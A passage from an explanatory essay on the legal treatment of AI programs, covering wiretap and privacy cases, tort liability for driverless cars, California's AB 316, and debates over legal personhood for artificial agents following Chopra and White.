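More recently, in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), callers complained that Google's software had transcribed their customer service calls to other companies and suggested replies to the staff. The federal judge let them proceed under section 631(a) because they had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own AI models, and they did not have to show that it had done so. This is close to the 2007 paper's test of what a program is "able and empowered to do", but the judge considered the company's capability rather than the program's. Other judges have been more sympathetic to software suppliers. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the court treated a supplier as an extension of the website that hired it, providing a tool much like a tape recorder.

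Machines can also affect privacy in ways that don't depend on what they know. Calo (2010), in *Peeping HALs*, accepts the usual concern that AI lets people monitor others on a scale that was once impractical. For example, a computer can listen to thousands of calls at once, while each call used to need a human listener. But he is more interested in robots and programs that seem like people. Research shows that people react to such machines as though they were human, including by feeling watched. A humanoid robot in a bedroom could therefore take away someone's solitude even if it recorded nothing.

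Under Chopra and White's theory, the robot would not violate privacy in that case, because it has gathered no knowledge to attribute to anyone. The theory works better for a scanner that users never notice, so they don't feel watched. Calo thought American privacy law was badly prepared for the robot because the law concentrates on flows of information, and attributing knowledge has the same limitation.

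### When a program injures someone

Chopra and White cover physical and financial harm in their fourth chapter, on tort, the law of civil wrongs. They first discuss which analogy to use, then divide the possible rules by whether the law treats the program as an instrument or as an actor. They consider the program's suppliers and the program itself separately. Driverless cars are a natural test case. Chopra advertised the 2012 symposium by reminding readers of a newspaper article on the legal problems that Google's autonomous cars were causing. In The Nation, he asked whether the law should treat such a car like a pet, a child or something else.

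The table shows what the main rules of American law would generally require if a driverless taxi hit a cyclist, though the details vary by state.

| Rule | What the cyclist must show | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (instrument) | Someone failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by ignoring a safety warning | The careless person or company |
| Product liability (instrument) | The car or its software was defective, and the defect caused the crash | The manufacturer or another supplier |
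| Employer's liability (actor) | The car did something that would be wrongful in a human driver, in the course of its work | The taxi company, even if it took every care |
| Animal analogy (actor) | The car is like a wild animal, or like a pet whose owner knew it was dangerous | The owner |
| Child analogy (actor) | The person in charge failed to supervise the car properly | The person in charge |

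The instrument rules work well when the cyclist can find a mistake. They work less well if the taxi company followed every instruction and nobody can identify a defect in software that learned its behaviour from data. Respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers answer for their employees' wrongs, would spare the cyclist from proving that the company was careless.

The cyclist would still have to show that the car did something wrong, but that may be easier than it sounds. Courts judge negligence mainly by comparing what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, so a judge could ask whether a careful driver would have braked and would not have to decide what the car believed. The analogy is harder to apply to wrongs that require a particular intention, such as fraud, where a court would need something like the intentional stance.

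Liability under the animal analogy depends on what the owner knew, as does much of negligence law, so attributing a program's knowledge to its company could matter here too. If the taxi company's software had logged forty near misses at the same junction and could readily use those records, Chopra and White's definition implies that the software knew the junction was dangerous. The company would then know it too, even if no engineer had read the log. This may be a more useful application of their theory than the privacy cases, because a company could otherwise protect itself by not checking the records.

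Later scholars have developed the idea of employer's liability. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) recommends strict liability, which does not depend on fault, for accidents involving AI. It bases this on respondeat superior rather than on analogies with products, animals, slaves or "electronic persons". *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* is even closer to Chopra and White's view. It would hold the people or companies that deploy autonomous machines liable for the harm the machines do, and it classifies the machines as "pure legal agents without legal personhood".

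Both proposals need a principal, and it is not always obvious who that is. The taxi company is a good candidate because it chose to put the car on the road and profits from the fares. With a private car, the owner decides where to go, but the manufacturer's software determines how the car gets there. *Machines Without Principals* argues that today's machines are agents or instruments of people and companies who can answer for them, while fully autonomous machines may be different enough to require new liability rules. Chopra and White could reply that someone still deploys even a fully autonomous car, but that person may have almost no influence over how it drives.

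In an old case, a motorist named Packin blamed his cruise control for his speeding, but the judge held that a person who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still "driving" it. According to Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes*, this was sensible because Packin had turned on the cruise control and set the speed, so his responsibility matched his control. Someone asleep in the back of a driverless car controls much less. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act addresses that difference. According to interface, a European think tank, it moves liability from the human occupant to manufacturers or software developers once a vehicle is sufficiently autonomous.

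### What legislators are doing about autonomous harm

An employer is usually not liable for what an employee does entirely outside the job, such as driving off in the company van to rob a shop. This exception to employer's liability could become important for AI, because a company could make a similar argument about a program that behaved in a way nobody had asked for or expected.

California has barred the simplest version of that excuse. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability, and an injured person must still establish a ground for liability such as negligence. The statute therefore gives injured people less than respondeat superior would, since it does not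 make a careful company pay damages. But it applies to developers as well as users, and a court can enforce it without deciding whether a program is an agent or a tool.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under Chopra and White's theory, an injured person would first sue whoever deployed the program, much as a customer hurt by a careless waiter sues the restaurant, whereas under the draft they would sue the company that built the model. The difference matters considerably to a small business using a model that it did not train and cannot inspect. Holding the developer liable may also make better economic sense, because the developer has more opportunity to prevent the behaviour, although a business that gives a model access to its bank account has some control over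 the damage.

The remaining defendant in Chopra and White's chapter is the program itself, which an injured cyclist could sue only if the law made it a legal person.

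## Could an artificial agent be a legal person?

If the cyclist could sue the taxi's software, the program would need money to pay damages and someone to speak for it in court. These needs don't rule out legal personhood. A company is a legal person even though it acts only through people, and so is a small child who owns a house but needs an adult to deal with a claim about it. In the last chapter of their book, Chopra and White consider whether a program could have a similar status, or one closer to an adult's.

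Chopra and White conclude that artificial agents could in principle meet the conditions for both dependent and independent legal personality. They do not ask the law to grant either yet, because legal agency is enough for now. Most early contributors to the 2012 symposium nevertheless skipped the chapters on contracts and knowledge in favor of the one on personhood. Chopra admitted that the personhood chapter was "sexier", but complained that readers might think the book advocated personhood "tout court", and not just in law. The title of his 2014 essay for The Nation, *Computer Programs Are People, Too*, probably reinforced that impression.

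*Legal Personhood* (Kurki 2023) divides human beings into active and passive legal persons, much like the distinction between independent and dependent persons. An adult of sound mind is active, managing their own affairs and taking responsibility for them. An infant is passive because other people administer its rights. A program would be an unusual dependent person, because it can already place orders and send payments by itself. It would need a human mainly for tasks such as hiring a lawyer or deciding whether to settle a claim.

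In a talk at Yale in December 2013, summarised in IEET's *Personhood Beyond the Human*, Chopra suggested that existing law could perhaps accommodate a form of dependent personality for some programs. According to the book, independent personality will probably have to wait until agents have more sophisticated capacities.

### The argument from history

Chopra and White's argument begins with the fact that the law has never treated being human as necessary or sufficient for personhood. They mention companies and ships, as well as legal systems that have recognised temples, idols, spirits and the dead as persons. Some humans, including slaves, have lacked the status. In Roman law the male head of a family held rights on behalf of his wife and children, and until the middle of the 19th century English law mostly gave a married woman no legal personality separate from her husband's.

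These examples show that a legislature could make a program a legal person, but they support two different reasons for doing so. Legal systems made ships and companies persons because it was useful, not to correct an injustice. Slaves and married women, however, had interests of their own, which the law wrongly ignored. Only the first reason applies to a program unless it has interests too, and we can't determine from these examples whether it does.

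Some courts are stricter and require a legal person to be able to bear duties as well as hold rights, as a New York court did in a 2014 case about chimpanzees. Kurki objects that this would exclude infants. The test might also admit a program with a bank account but exclude a chimpanzee, because only the program could pay damages. If so, the ability to bear duties is a poor guide to who needs the law's protection. In his Yale talk, Chopra argued that taking personhood for programs seriously was not anti-humanistic and should make people more sympathetic to animals' rights.

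### What would count in a program's favour?

In the second half of their 2004 paper, Chopra and White consider what a legislature might look for before granting personhood. They find that almost no attribute is essential, because for nearly every one, some existing legal person lacks it.

The fact that nobody can imprison a program need not prevent it from being a legal person, since nobody can imprison a company either, and companies pay fines. Chopra and White also imagine a program with a moral sense, meaning one that would change its goals and behaviour if threatened with punishment. That definition seems too generous, since a program could learn to avoid penalties without any idea that it had done wrong. They also suggest a more demanding test, on which a program "might well qualify" as a moral person if it had internal commands, was autonomous enough to disobey them and knew when it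 was doing wrong. But engineers try hard to prevent that kind of disobedience, so a reliable program would have a weaker claim to moral personhood on this test than one that disobeyed.

Even a moral sense does not determine whether something is a legal person. Infants are legal persons despite having little or no moral sense, while dogs, which often know what their owners forbid, are not legal persons. Chopra and White think the difference is that infants resemble the adults who make the law, since they are the same species and will grow up to be like them.

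They give more weight to money. A program that could receive, hold and pay money, and stay solvent, would be a more plausible defendant than one that relied on intermediaries. They also point out that a company cannot do any of this without people, so technical inability does not rule out legal personhood. In the book's conclusion, which Chopra reprints in *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)* (2013), they ask whether users would have enough incentive to entrust programs with more money and decisions, whether users could give the programs adequate capital, and whether this would require special registers or insurance. But a user who can fund a program may not want to. For example, a taxi company that could direct injured cyclists' claims to its software would want the software to own as little as possible.

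Chopra and White give consciousness less weight than many philosophers do. The law denied personality to slaves and married women, though they were fully conscious. It grants personality to companies, which have no consciousness, and people keep their legal status while asleep or in a coma. Chopra and White also call it misguided to ask whether programs have experiences, because people confirm that others experience the world as they do only by agreeing with one another about it, and programs do not perceive the same world.

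The sleeper is a weak example, because a sleeping person has been conscious and normally will be again. The authors acknowledge that people in a permanent vegetative state often lose many of their rights. Their argument shows that something can have a company's kind of personhood without being conscious. Anyone comparing programs to slaves would also need to know whether a program can have interests without being conscious, and the argument does not establish that it can.

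Chopra and White also suggest that a complex program might be the best immediate authority on its own mental states. To find out why a person did something, a court usually asks them rather than examining their neurons, and it might have to question a sophisticated program in the same way. The answers would be useful only if they were accurate, and a program can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision.

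Identity over time is a harder problem. Several copies of a program may count as one agent or many. Chopra and White reply that human beings also change rapidly, both physically and psychologically, and that people treat each human being as a single person because social life would make little sense otherwise. The law could adopt a similar convention for programs and fix each one's identity in a register. But a human debtor cannot escape a debt by copying himself and retiring the original, so the register would need a rule to prevent programs from doing so.

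Much of this discussion builds on an earlier law review article, Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). Solum asked whether an AI could legally serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit, rather than whether artificial intelligence is possible. He wanted to find the "cash value" of philosophical arguments, meaning their practical consequences. For example, if a critic says that a program merely imitates intelligence, a court can ask how that affects the people whose money the program manages.

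Chopra and White adopt two of Solum's conclusions. Arguments that a program lacks some essential ingredient, such as a soul or free will, would either fail in light of jurors' actual experience of such programs or rely on values that a pluralistic society does not share. The argument that a program must belong to whoever made it also fails, because parents do not own their children. Solum thought that evidence from both a program's behaviour and its underlying processes would be a good reason to credit it with a real mind. Chopra and White are less sure that the underlying processes matter, and doubt that a legal system would deny a program legal personality because of its internal design if it behaved in the right ways.

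### Whose interests does personhood serve?

*Rights for Autonomous Artificial Agents?* (Chopra, 2010), a short essay for computer scientists, gives two reasons why the law might grant rights to programs. One is to protect other people. For example, making a program a legal agent protects its user and the people who deal with it. The other is that programs might become so involved in social, political and legal institutions that nobody could describe their role coherently without changing their legal status.

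Companies illustrate the first reason. Chopra writes that in making them persons "we did not promote or elevate corporations; we attended to the interests of humans". He thought artificial agents had "a long way to go" before anyone could accept them as persons in the philosophical sense. But limited legal personhood might become the best strategy before then, as it did for companies.

The book's conclusion develops the second reason. According to the passage Chopra reprints, personhood depends on relationships, so a program might need to become more than a commercial go-between. The authors give the examples of robots that provide medical care or companionship. They also expect relationships to form more readily once people naturally credit programs with *second-order intentionality*, meaning beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. For example, a companion robot might seem to want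 its owner to believe it was listening.

This makes personhood depend partly on how people feel about a product, and companies can design products to produce those feelings. Gervais and Nay, by contrast, argue that when a developer builds in simulated empathy, the user's reliance is a designed outcome, and a court should count it as a reason to hold the developer responsible. It would be strange if the same feature also helped the product become a legal person.

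Chopra and White's closing remark fits awkwardly with the practical approach. In both the 2004 paper and the book, they predict that once artificial agents have a great deal of executive power, continuing to deny them personhood would gain nothing and would at best be "chauvinistic". But if people grant personhood to serve human interests, they can withhold it for the same reason without being prejudiced. The charge of chauvinism makes sense only if the agents have a claim to personhood that doesn't depend on human interests.

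*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay written after the arrival of ChatGPT, singles out that remark. It contrasts recent arguments for AI personhood with Christopher Stone's 1972 case for giving trees and rivers legal standing. Stone wanted people to be able to use the law to act on their environmental values. The essay argues that later writers instead infer people's obligations to AI from how it behaves. This is a fair criticism of Chopra's second reason for granting rights, but his first is much like Stone's. The essay also calls Chopra and White's idea of agency a "necessary building block" for personhood. It may be one, but recognizing agency doesn't require granting personhood, since Roman masters used slaves as agents without making them persons.

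### Objections at the symposium

Several contributors in 2012 accepted that personhood was possible but asked whether anyone needed it. According to Chopra, Sonia Katyal of Fordham University was positive about the chapter but wondered whether the case for artificial agents was yet as strong as the historical case for companies. He said her question helped him think about how to make such a case from legal and empirical evidence, which he only alluded to in his reply.

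Katyal's comparison sets a high standard. Incorporation lets thousands of strangers put money into a business that can outlive them, and it is hard to name anything comparable that a program could do only if it were a legal person. Chopra and White had warned in 2004 against overstating legal convenience, since many large businesses operate well as partnerships.

James Grimmelmann objected that the law has other ways to handle complex systems. His first post, on The Laboratorium, discusses companies, nations, Wikipedia and "the market". People talk about the market as if it had opinions, such as a dislike of home loans, but nobody can sue it. The law regulates the banks and investors instead. According to Chopra, Grimmelmann pointed out in a follow-up that personhood was not inevitable. Chopra welcomed both posts as illustrations of the law's pragmatism. They are compatible with his book,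 which claims only that personhood is an available option.

Solum returned to the subject with a thought experiment about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like humans but have no conscious experience. They are a useful test of whether experience should matter to legal status. Chopra responded by asking how people would react if extraterrestrials petitioned for legal personhood. Most readers would probably agree that an intelligent alien should not be denied personhood because of its species. But they may also assume that the alien is conscious, so the example helps Chopra much more against the objection that programs are not human than against the objection that they are not conscious.

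Ugo Pagallo accepted the book's analysis of agency and questioned several parts of its argument for personhood. Chopra replied that they agreed more than it had first seemed. That is plausible, because supporting legal agency now while doubting personhood is close to what the book recommends. They could still disagree about whether personhood should remain a goal for later.

Frank Pasquale raised a problem that Chopra regretted not answering during the symposium. People were using bots in political campaigns, and the bots were arguably contributing to political speech. American companies already have some constitutional rights, so a legislature that made programs legal persons to simplify lawsuits might also prompt claims that they have freedom of speech. Chopra and White had noted in 2004 that legal personality is a step towards constitutional protection, although not every legal person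 receives every protection. A statute could list the rights it grants, but courts would ultimately decide which constitutional rights the programs had.

### Personhood since the book

The idea came closest to official adoption in Europe. In February 2017 the European Parliament recommended considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. Hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against it, and later EU proposals dropped the idea, as *Tool or Colleague?* recounts.

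Some American states have moved to rule out legal personhood for artificial intelligence. In 2022 Idaho passed a law against granting it, in 2023 North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. The Idaho and Utah laws also cover animals and features of the natural environment, so they respond as much to the campaign for rights of nature as to AI.

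These statutes block legal personhood for artificial agents, which Chopra and White thought might come later, but still allow the legal agency without personhood that they recommended. A court in Utah could still attribute a program's contract to its user. However, the Restatement of Agency requires an agent to be a person. Powell's solution was to recognise autonomous systems as persons for that limited purpose, which the statutes make harder. A court in these states would have to drop the requirement, as Chopra and White prefer, or call the program a tool.

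Courts elsewhere seem unlikely to create AI persons on their own. The legal scholar Nadia Banteka, whom *Tool or Colleague?* cites, recommends that lawyers stop reasoning by analogy and look at the evidence. When American courts have decided whether an artificial entity was a legal person, they have most often looked for a statute that made it one, or asked whether it could sue and be sued. The second test is circular, since the ability to sue is part of what personhood provides. Judges have sometimes asked whether the entity consists of individual people, as a company does and a program does not. They have paid very little attention to autonomy, intelligence or awareness, the qualities that most interest philosophers. This supports Chopra and White's expectation that personhood would have to come from a legislature.

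Gervais and Nay argue that legislatures should not grant legal personhood either. They separate *status*, whether a program is a person with rights, from *attribution*, who is responsible for its conduct. Like Chopra and White, they think a court can describe a program as acting intentionally without claiming anything about its inner life. In one experiment, they told an AI agent to build a web server with a login system and then introduced a series of failures, including missing software and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent never substituted a different goal, and it hardly ever just repeated a command that had failed. Courts treat such persistence in humans as evidence of purpose.

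The experiment supports using intentional language about programs, but it doesn't support legal personhood for them, as Gervais and Nay recognise. Animals also pursue goals persistently, and the law holds their owners liable for the damage.

Gervais and Nay oppose personhood partly because they consider it a "blunt instrument". A court can treat a program's conduct as intentional in a negligence claim without deciding that the program can own property, whereas personhood brings many legal consequences at once. But legislatures can limit those consequences as much as they like, which weakens the argument. Children, for example, are legal persons but cannot vote. Gervais and Nay concede that if personhood is merely a collection of legal rules, their disagreement with its supporters narrows considerably.

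Their better argument is that personhood would add a defendant that nobody can effectively fine or collect from, whereas attribution always leads back to a developer, a business or a user. Personhood might also let the humans who control the program shift the blame to it. Chopra and White's comparison with companies strengthens this worry, since people already use companies with few assets to avoid paying debts.

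Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, takes the opposite view and proposes limited legal personhood. Brensing argues that existing law cannot satisfactorily attribute some consequential actions of autonomous systems to their developers, operators or users, and that uncertainty about machine consciousness does not justify inaction. Brensing treats personhood as a practical instrument, as Chopra did in his 2010 essay. But personhood fills the gap in responsibility only if the new legal person can pay compensation. Gervais and Nay suggest a compulsory insurance scheme, which could compensate victims without creating a legal person.

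Attribution also has a gap, which Gervais and Nay mention. Under the law of several American states, an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is already a legal person, so the program can make contracts in the company's name and spend its money, and a statute denying personhood to AI does not obviously prevent this. In Chopra and White's terms, the company is a dependent legal person and the program is the agent through which it acts. An injured customer could sue the company, but it might have very little money and no human making its decisions.
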